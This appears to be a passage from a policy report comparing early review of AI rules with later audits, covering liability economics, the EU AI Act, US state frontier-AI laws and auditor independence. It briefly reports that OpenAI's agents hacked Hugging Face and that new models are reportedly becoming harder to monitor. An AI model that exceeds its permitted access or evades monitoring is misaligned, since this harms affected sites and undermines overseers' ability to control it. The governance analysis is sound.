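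| Checks | Chance of a problem if faults and deviations are independent | Chance if every faulty rule also has a deviating system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.5% | 15.0% |
| Review alone | 17.6% | 15.0% |
| Audit alone | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| Both | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Perfect audit, no review | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Perfect review, no audit | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Auditing does better than review here only because deviations are more common than faults and the auditor removes more of them. If the figures were swapped, review would do better. But however good the auditor becomes, the chance of a problem stays at 10% or more, because correcting a system doesn't fix faults in its rules.

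Faults and deviations probably aren't independent in practice, since a subject that is hard to write rules about may also be hard to build software for. The right-hand column assumes they overlap as much as possible. Review alone cuts the share of faulty rules from 10% to 3%, but this doesn't change the column's figure because a case with two problems is counted only once.

The limits change if one problem causes the other. Suppose 15% of systems deviate, and a third of those do so only because two clauses contradict each other. A perfect review would prevent these deviations too, leaving 10% of systems deviating. A perfect audit would still leave 10% of rules faulty, because no change to the software can satisfy both clauses.

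The figures are also based on one rule per system, but one standard may govern many products. If a standard that governs twenty products is faulty, all twenty have the same problem. A reviewer can prevent the problem in all of them by fixing the standard, while an auditor usually has to work through the products one at a time.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Economists have long studied a similar choice, between the state setting safety rules in advance and letting victims sue for compensation after an accident. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; law journal version 1984) identified four conditions for choosing between them. Shavell (2008) explained how such conditions work in more detail in *Liability for accidents*.

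| Condition | Favours rules in advance | Favours liability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The authority knows more than the firm | The firm knows more than the authority |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the firm's assets | The firm could pay in full |
| Chance of a lawsuit | The harm is dispersed or hard to trace | Victims know who harmed them |
| Administrative cost | Accidents, and so lawsuits, would be common | Accidents are rare, so few cases need examining |

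Shavell concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. By the same criteria, liability alone is a poor way to control a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants, because few of them would learn that they had a case.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed the firm's choice as a formula. A firm that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise:

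x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, and h is the harm an accident would cause. The chance that a victim sues is q, and the firm's assets are y, so it can't pay more than y. If h is €1 million, y is €400,000 and q is one half, the firm expects an accident to cost it 0.5 × €400,000 = €200,000, so it takes only as much care as if the harm were a fifth of its true size. Courts could double the damages to make up for the victims who never sue, but this firm couldn't pay the doubled amount.

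A regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could cause, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous ones.

In the model, combining a standard with liability is usually best. The standard sets a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous firms beyond it. The best standard is then lower than it would be without liability. Liability alone is enough only if every victim sues and every firm can pay in full. If lawsuits are very unlikely or firms have very few assets, liability adds nothing to the standard.

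Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also concluded that liability and regulation work best together, and that the safety standard should be lower when they are combined. They argued that negligence liability, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, is inefficient by itself when there is uncertainty. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that this argument needs one more assumption, which they consider mild.

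This research is only indirectly relevant to the choice between review and auditing. Shavell's regulator sets a standard and makes firms meet it, but nobody in the model examines a draft of the standard for faults. A court is also not quite like an auditor, because in a negligence case it decides for itself how much care the firm should have taken. Under *strict liability*, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the court doesn't need a standard of care.

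Liability can partly make up for a faulty rule in a way that an audit against that rule cannot, because a firm that met a lax standard may still have to pay for the harm it caused. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that meeting a regulation should not protect a firm from negligence claims, because regulators can't afford to examine as many aspects of its behaviour as a court can.

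### A lender and its regulator

Gillis and colleagues built an economic model of the lender whose algorithm approves or refuses loans. The lender can use a risky model that approves many people, a conservative one that approves only very safe borrowers, or an imprecise one that nobody wants. The regulator likes wide access to credit in good times, but in bad times it worries about borrowers who can't repay. The table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units.

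| Model | Good times: lender / regulator | Bad times: lender / regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 5 | 2 / −1 |
| Conservative | 4 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

The lender's training data help predict the economy. The data are favourable three times in four, and good times then follow with a probability of two thirds. If the data are unfavourable, bad times are certain. The regulator wants the risky model after favourable data and the conservative one after unfavourable data, but the lender earns more from the risky model either way.

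Gillis and colleagues compared five ways of regulating the lender, where c is the cost of auditing its choice of model.

| Regime | Regulator's average payoff | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit of every model before release | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

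The heavy penalty replaces the lender's profit with a loss of 6, which makes the lender too cautious. Even after favourable data, the risky model would earn it only 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6 = 2 on average, while the conservative model would earn 3. The lender would be penalised for bad luck as well as bad decisions. An auditor who examines the choice of model can tell bad luck from a bad decision by checking what the training data showed at the time.

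Auditing every model before release beats the first three regimes if c is below 0.75. Auditing only after a bad outcome requires fewer audits, because a lender that follows the rule has a bad outcome only a quarter of the time. If c is 0.4, the regulator gets 2.35 from auditing every model and 2.65 from auditing only after bad outcomes.

These results depend heavily on the penalty. If a bad outcome only wiped out the lender's profit, the lender would choose the risky model after favourable data and the conservative one after unfavourable data, as the regulator wants. The regulator would then get the full 2.75 without paying for any audits. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the lighter penalty works in this example, but say it could fail if good times sometimes followed unfavourable data, because the lender might then gamble on the risky model.

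Auditing only after bad outcomes also requires the lender to believe that the regulator will carry out the audits. The lender in the model always complies, so the regulator must keep paying for audits that find no violations. A regulator that sees only a simplified description of the algorithm may also be unable to tell the risky algorithm from the conservative one, which would make either kind of audit useless.

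Gillis and colleagues conclude that penalties for outcomes can be enough when real conditions closely resemble the training data and the penalties are effective. When conditions are uncertain and penalties are limited, the regulator should check the trained model before release. Simple bans make most sense when other checks are very expensive, or when the regulator mainly objects to particular inputs.

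The model doesn't help much in deciding whether to review a rule, because its regulator never writes a bad rule by mistake. If the regulator wrongly required the conservative model every time, a perfect audit before release would enforce that rule and leave the regulator with 2 − c, which is worse than having no rule.

### The case for relying mainly on later checks

One reason to check only after harm occurs is that it can cost less. In an example from Shavell's 2012 paper, a restaurant fire would cause $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers costing $2,000 would cut the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, and an inspector would spend that on every restaurant. Owners would rather install sprinklers than risk paying damages, so a court that checks only after a fire would spend an average of 1% × $500 = $5 per restaurant.

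Random inspections reduce this difference but don't remove it. When more restaurants install sprinklers, fires and court cases become rarer, so courts can examine each case more thoroughly. But inspectors still have to visit just as often to keep the threat of inspection credible.

Shavell assumes for this comparison that owners can pay and that courts make no mistakes, and he still recommends regulation as well because harm can exceed a firm's assets and its cause can be hard to prove. Waiting for harm also works only if somebody notices it. A tenant notices when a payment stops, but if the housing software misses a claim it should have flagged, perhaps nobody will. The sprinkler example is also only about when to check for sprinklers, and somebody still has to decide whether they are the right precaution.

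Rules about AI can also go out of date quickly. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They note that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and became able to interpret and create images. In early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs began using text-only models to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no internal audit had tested.

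But an outdated standard also misleads the auditor who checks systems against it. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards, which would mean reviewing rules more often. They also want auditors to examine how developers build a system, because tampering with training data can be undetectable in the finished model.

Drafters may also lack information that only real use can provide, as Shavell's regulator does when it sets one standard for every firm. That is a good reason to treat a figure such as the 20% threshold as provisional. Review is still useful, because a reader can find a contradiction between two clauses without knowing how anyone will use the software.

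The objection that review causes delay is the hardest to answer in general, because the cost of delay varies so much. Suppose the housing software would save the city €50,000 a month, and reviewing the draft takes three months. With the invented rates above, review prevents a fault 7% of the time (70% of 10%). Ignoring the reviewers' pay, the review is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than about €2.1 million (€150,000 / 0.07). A one-week review would be worthwhile if a fault would cost more than about €165,000. So the objection is strong against a slow review of a minor rule, but it hardly applies to an afternoon spent running the draft on last year's claims.

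### The case for relying mainly on earlier checks

The main argument for acting early is that some harms are irreversible. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers cases where compensation is only partial, as after a death or serious injury, and potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. In such cases, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with safety rules set in advance.

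Several proposals for AI follow a similar logic. Gillis and colleagues report that Anderljung and co-authors suggested in 2023 requiring developers to get a government licence to build models for some safety-critical industries, such as air travel and power generation. Tutt (2017) and Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed requiring companies to show that their models are fair before release, much as US drug companies must get approval before selling a new medicine.

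Later checks would still be necessary under these proposals, because a system can pass the approval test and behave differently in use, as Volkswagen's cars did. The official who grants approval also takes the criteria as given, and may approve a dangerous system or block a safe one if the criteria are wrong. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a reason to review the criteria carefully as well as test the system.

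Waiting can cause permanent harm too. A hospital that delays a reliable warning system for a year may lose patients the system would have helped save. Regulators therefore have to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from going ahead, even when lives are at stake.

A city can choose a different approach for each clause. If the housing software flags a claim unnecessarily, a caseworker loses a few minutes, so the city could try clause 1 for a month and then adjust the threshold. Clause 3 deserves a careful review and a test before launch, even if both cause delay, because a tenant may be evicted if the software wrongly stops a payment.

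### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gradual approach to regulating the most capable AI systems. Regulators would start with broad principles, such as a requirement that these systems be safe and secure, and closely oversee how developers follow them. A more specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Regulators would set some specific rules from the start, and Schuett and colleagues expect them to add more over time.

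Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, and they give developers more certainty about what to do. But they can encourage box-ticking, and they become outdated quickly, whereas principles adapt better to new circumstances.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendation, and say that a regime with more rules might be better if these are wrong:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
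- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The approach changes who writes the detailed text, but someone still has to review it. Suppose the city requires only that the housing software "use caseworkers' time well". The supplier must then decide which claims to flag, and might propose the same 20% threshold. City officials must judge whether that threshold is adequate, and an auditor must still check whether the software follows it. If nobody judges the supplier's version, the supplier has in effect written its own rule, even though its interests differ from the public's.

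Much therefore depends on how well the regulator can oversee companies. If regulators have limited expertise, that is a reason to prefer broad principles, but it also makes close oversight difficult. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments urgently build regulators' capacity and have third parties help with oversight. Without that capacity, clear rules that a less expert inspector can enforce may work better, even if they are somewhat crude.

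### How each check helps the other

A reviewer can make an auditor's job much easier. The redrafted clause 3, for example, requires caseworkers to record a reason for each stopped payment, and an auditor will need those records as evidence.

In the invented example, auditors remove 80% of deviations. If vague wording reduced this to 40%, 9% of systems would still deviate after the audit. With both checks in place, the chance of at least one problem would then rise from 5.9% to about 11.7% (1 − 0.97 × 0.91). Reviewers who check only whether a rule is fair or lawful, and not whether an auditor can test it, could lose much of the benefit of auditing.

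Auditors in turn give reviewers facts that were not available when they read the draft. If the housing logs show that caseworkers rarely find an overpayment among seasonal workers, the city has a reason to change clause 1. But an audit finding doesn't by itself show what needs to change. If the auditor obtains tax records and finds 60 overpaid claims that the software never flagged, there could be several explanations.

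| What the auditor discovers | Source of the problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A bug removes some claims from the list | System | Fix the software and check the claims it missed |
| The supplier's manual tells staff to enter income after tax, but the software needs income before tax | Documentation | Correct the manual and re-enter the figures |
| The claimants' incomes rose by 15%, below the 20% threshold | Rule | Ask the drafters to reconsider the threshold |
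| A factory closure filled the list, and these claims ranked below the 5% limit | Unusual circumstances | None, if the city accepted this risk when it set the limit |

To tell these apart, the auditor can ask whether software that followed the clauses perfectly, with the correct figures, would have flagged the claims. If not, either the rule needs changing or the city has to accept the result. If so, the auditor should look for a fault in the software or in the instructions staff followed.

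The wrong correction can make things worse. If the supplier responds to the 15% rises by lowering the threshold in the software, the software will break clause 1, and the next auditor will report a deviation. If the city rewrites the clause to match software with a bug, the system will pass its next audit with the bug still in place. The auditor should therefore report the source of the problem along with the number of missed claims.

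Unequal results can be easier to trace to their causes when an algorithm makes the decisions than when people do. Gillis and colleagues cite research by Kleinberg and co-authors, who argue that investigators can inspect a trained model and link unequal results to particular choices its developers made. A caseworker often can't explain a decision that precisely. But investigators need access to the model, and they may not understand a very complex one well enough to make those links.

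A finding may also have more than one source. The auditor can correct the suspected faults one at a time in a copy of the software and rerun the same 60 claims after each correction. If the software flags 45 of them once the bug is fixed, the bug explains those 45. If correcting the income figures adds another 5, the remaining 10 probably result from the rule or from unusual circumstances, and the auditor can send those cases to the drafters.

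## Who audits AI today, against which document, and how independently?

The housing auditor could send ten puzzling cases back to the drafters because the supplier, the drafters and the auditor were separate parties. In practice, these roles are rarely so separate. As of December 2026, AI companies do most of the checking of their own systems, often against documents they also wrote. Governments in Europe and the United States are gaining powers to check systems themselves or require an outside audit, but many of these powers are new or haven't taken effect yet.

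### Europe: the provider, the national authority and the Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system is the first to check it in use. The company must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as people use it (*post-market monitoring*). A public authority in each member state can also investigate the system (*market surveillance*). The European Commission has separate powers over *general-purpose* models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for many different tasks.

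| | Post-market monitoring | Market surveillance | Evaluation of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider | A national authority | The Commission, or experts it appoints |
| Against which text | The Act and the provider's own monitoring plan | The Act and any cited standards | The Act's duties for these models |
| Access | The provider's own records and users' reports | Documentation and data, and source code if other checks are not enough | Possibly everything, including the model's weights |
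| Who pays | The provider | The public | The public |
| Who reviewed the text first | Legislators reviewed the Act, but usually no outsider has to review the plan | Legislators reviewed the Act, and the Commission reviews standards | Legislators reviewed the Act |

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) described the Act, then still a proposal, as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under other names. Mökander and colleagues asked legislators to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria, which harmonised standards are now meant to provide, and to strengthen safeguards where providers assess themselves. The final Act still allows self-assessment for most systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including public benefits. The housing supplier could therefore write the documentation, declare that the software complies, and monitor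 it afterwards. The national authority could review this work, but no outsider would have to.

National authorities can demand more information than most private auditors see, including training data. But they must choose which of many products to examine, and they have little reason to choose one whose faults nobody complains about, such as failing to flag a claim. Providers of Annex III systems have until December 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge how well this oversight works.

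The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come sooner. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about marketing, they were due to start in August 2026 for new models and a year later for older ones. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In March the Commission published draft rules for using these powers, and it planned to adopt the rules by the end of June. Under the draft, the Commission could demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, as well as "all levels of access granted to employees". It could also make the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the company to watch the test.

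Anyone could comment on the draft for four weeks. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected on the first day that the clause on employees' access set a different standard for each provider. The criticism is reasonable, because a company that keeps most of its staff away from sensitive systems might have to give the Commission less access than a careless one.

In November 2026 the Commission used a milder tool and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

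Companies write their own answers to the Commission's questions. Several civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

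### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on *frontier* developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The three laws share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit *catastrophic risks*, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

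| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who checks | State officials | State officials | An independent auditor every year, and state officials |
| Against which text | The law and the developer's framework | The law and the developer's framework | The law and the developer's framework |
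| What they see | Published documents, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers' tips | Published documents and incident reports | The developer's internal controls (auditor) and the audit report (officials) |
| Who pays | The state | Developers, through fees | Developers, through fees and by paying the auditor |
| Outside approval of the framework | Not required | Not required | Not required |

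SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Someone must notice a breach before the state can act on it, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), but this is much less demanding than having to pass an audit.

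Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials verify their claims. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It concludes that SB 53 provides for companies to disclose what they intend to do, but that catastrophic risks call for verifying that they comply.

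New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act. The requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Trade groups such as NetChoice had argued that the Illinois requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards.

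The NYU centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law gives them a reason to develop the missing methods. That is plausible, but the incentive doesn't guarantee good methods. New York City's hiring law also created a market for audits, but the calculations it prescribes can still miss bias.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Illinois auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, identify material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. The developer hires the auditor, who must be free of certain conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Some employers in New York City paid for a bias audit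 and then declined to publish it, which an Illinois developer may not do.

### What a compliance audit leaves open

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay a release if the model correctly answers more than 90% of a set of expert questions about pathogens. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test, what the score was, and whether it delayed the release. If the score was 85%, the company complied, even if a model that scores 60% is dangerous. The Illinois law requires frameworks to define risk thresholds, so an auditor can report a missing threshold, but a badly chosen one would pass the audit.

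Some commitments are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. The company keeps this commitment whether or not it consults anyone. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

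*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an adequacy review, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%.

The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company may also behave better than its document suggests. Still, a typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors, so the field's youth explains only part of the shortfall.

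Nobody has to respond to a study like this, and several proposals would give adequacy reviews more weight. The NYU centre wants states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework. California took a step in this direction in September 2026, when its governor signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bans unregistered auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, testified in favour of outside audits at hearings on the bills.

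Before the bills passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a "minimum compliance standard" and a separate "advanced safety standard" in an analysis. If California adopts both, an auditor could report that a company meets the first and fails the second, and readers would learn something about adequacy as well as compliance.

Homewood and colleagues suggest the easier step of having compliance reviewers list every commitment that needs a more precise definition. The company could then rewrite those passages before the next review. This would help with vague promises, but the list would not include a precise threshold of 90%.

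The main objection to compulsory adequacy reviews is that nobody yet knows what an adequate framework looks like. The NYU centre accepts that safety benchmarks are contested, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments can entrench ineffective policies by acting too early. These are good reasons not to write a figure into law, but weaker reasons not to have an outsider ask why the company chose 90%.

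The European Commission may be able to go further than checking whether a provider has met its obligations. It can also evaluate a general-purpose model for *systemic risks*, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Finding a serious risk in a model that complied with its framework is good evidence that the framework is inadequate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term he now uses for AI, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of checks:

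- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord morally binding, but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

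Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that under the accord, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The accord names some areas the controls must cover, such as cybersecurity and biological threats, but each company decides how strict its controls should be. In accounting terms, the auditor tests operating effectiveness but not design effectiveness, so a company with weak controls that work as planned would pass.

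The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

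The auditor may therefore be hired a month before the standards are published. This need not do much harm, because arranging staff and access takes time before an audit can start. The auditor could also read the draft standards and point out clauses that nobody could test. But a contract signed in December has to define the audit's scope before anyone outside the company knows what the standards will cover. If the scope is too narrow, the auditor may have no right to examine the parts that turn out to matter.

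An early auditor could also end up helping to write the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm's objectivity can be questioned if it helped design the controls it assesses, and notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An early auditor could help protect its objectivity by reporting untestable clauses and leaving the company to rewrite them.

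Outsiders cannot read another federal text, the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that the administration developed under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework mainly concerns pre-deployment testing, but like any rule, it can contain faults. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House would not publish it, although officials had gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. In a coalition letter the following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release it.

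Some secrecy may be justified, since developers could train their models on published test questions. But the government could publish its criteria and keep the questions secret. Independent experts currently can't check the criteria for faults, though the companies being tested can.

### Do outside findings change what companies do?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) provides the best available evidence on whether companies act on outside evaluators' findings. It covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models.

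The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and looked for a specific, proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or restricted access. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies probably ignored fewer than 86% of the significant findings, but outsiders can't tell how many fewer. The researchers counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and linked it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a weakness would look the same as one that did nothing. It may have had good reasons to stay quiet, such as not drawing attackers' attention to the weakness.

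The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs, like those regulators use for medicines, energy and finance. The Illinois law provides some of this, because officials receive the audit report and can ask about it later. Under the accord, the company and its board committee are responsible for repairs, and none of the four layers requires them to tell the public what the auditor found.

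### Auditors whom the audited company pays

In Illinois and under the accord, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that small audit firms have the most to lose. But companies also look for auditors with good reputations, which gives auditors a reason to be strict.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a harsh report carries a 40% chance of losing a client worth €5 million, an expected cost of €2 million. A lenient report would cost the auditor €50 million in business from other clients, but only if somebody discovers what it left out. The lenient report is then cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 4%. Published reports and inspections of auditors' files make discovery more likely.

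The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's fraudulent accounts, as evidence that auditors stake their reputations on their work. The case also shows that the risk of collapse doesn't always keep an auditor honest.

Some of the people commenting on this question sell audits or advice about them. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which provides AI assessments and could gain business from stricter requirements for assessors. Cooley advises companies on how to prepare for audits. These interests are a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but Desai's point about firms that assess their own designs is still sound.

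In the EU, the Commission would choose and pay any outside expert who evaluates a general-purpose model. Under the draft rules, the Commission must check whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the expert and provider had a contract in the previous 12 months. This is a much clearer test of independence than anything in the accord, but it could count against the people who know the models best, because evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already work with frontier developers.

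Homewood and colleagues rate such organisations high on AI expertise but low on experience with compliance reviews. They give the four largest accounting firms the opposite ratings, and suggest combining the two. A state could also choose the auditor itself and recover the cost from developers, though its officials would need enough expertise to choose well. New York and Illinois already charge developers fees to help pay for administering their laws, so they have a way to collect the money.

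Close access can weaken an auditor's independence too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko put the idea to several experts in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worried that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise their friends. Rotating auditors would help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

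Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, expects decisions about what to redact to be political and commercial anyway. Illinois reduces this problem by having the developer publish a redacted audit report and send the full report to officials, who can judge whether the redactions were justified.

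Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded levels of assurance, so that a brief check with limited access doesn't carry the same weight as an in-depth investigation.

### Should one body write the rules and audit against them?

The European Commission comes close to doing both. Its AI Office explains the law to the committee that drafts AI standards, helps assess those standards, and enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also writes templates, including one for the *fundamental rights impact assessment* that some users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, must complete before using them. The Commission is taking comments on the draft template until 15 January 2027 and has invited organisations to test it. Completed assessments will go to national authorities, so the AI Office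 will not be the first to check how people use its template.

Having one body both review AI rules and audit AI systems makes good use of scarce experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, contributors have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives developers' risk reports. If so few people understand the subject, two separate bodies may both be short of experts. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse.

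A single body can also correct its rules faster. If the housing auditor finds that clause 1 leads caseworkers to investigate honest seasonal workers, a drafter in the same office could start revising it that week.

People are slow to find fault with rules they wrote themselves. Suppose the officials who chose the 20% threshold also audit the software and discover that most of the flagged claims are honest. They could report that the threshold was a mistake, but it would be more comfortable to blame the software or the caseworkers. Having a separate organisation do the audit doesn't solve this if the auditor adopts the rule-writers' interpretation of the rule, as Australia's Ombudsman did when examining Robodebt.

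An auditor who wrote a rule probably has a stronger conflict of interest than one who only reviewed it. Accountants can judge both the design and the operation of a company's internal controls partly because they didn't create those controls. A reviewer who approved a draft also has some reputation at stake, but less than the author. A reasonable compromise is to have the same experts review drafts and audit systems while someone else writes the rules. If the experts publish their reviews, outsiders can later see which faults they missed.

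Under the White House accord, the companies meet to agree on standards, write their own internal ones, and choose the auditors. California's new scheme divides the work among more parties, with working groups to set standards for auditors, a state register to control who may audit, and private firms to carry out the audits. But California doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire one of those firms, and the developers still write the frameworks that SB 53 obliges them to follow.
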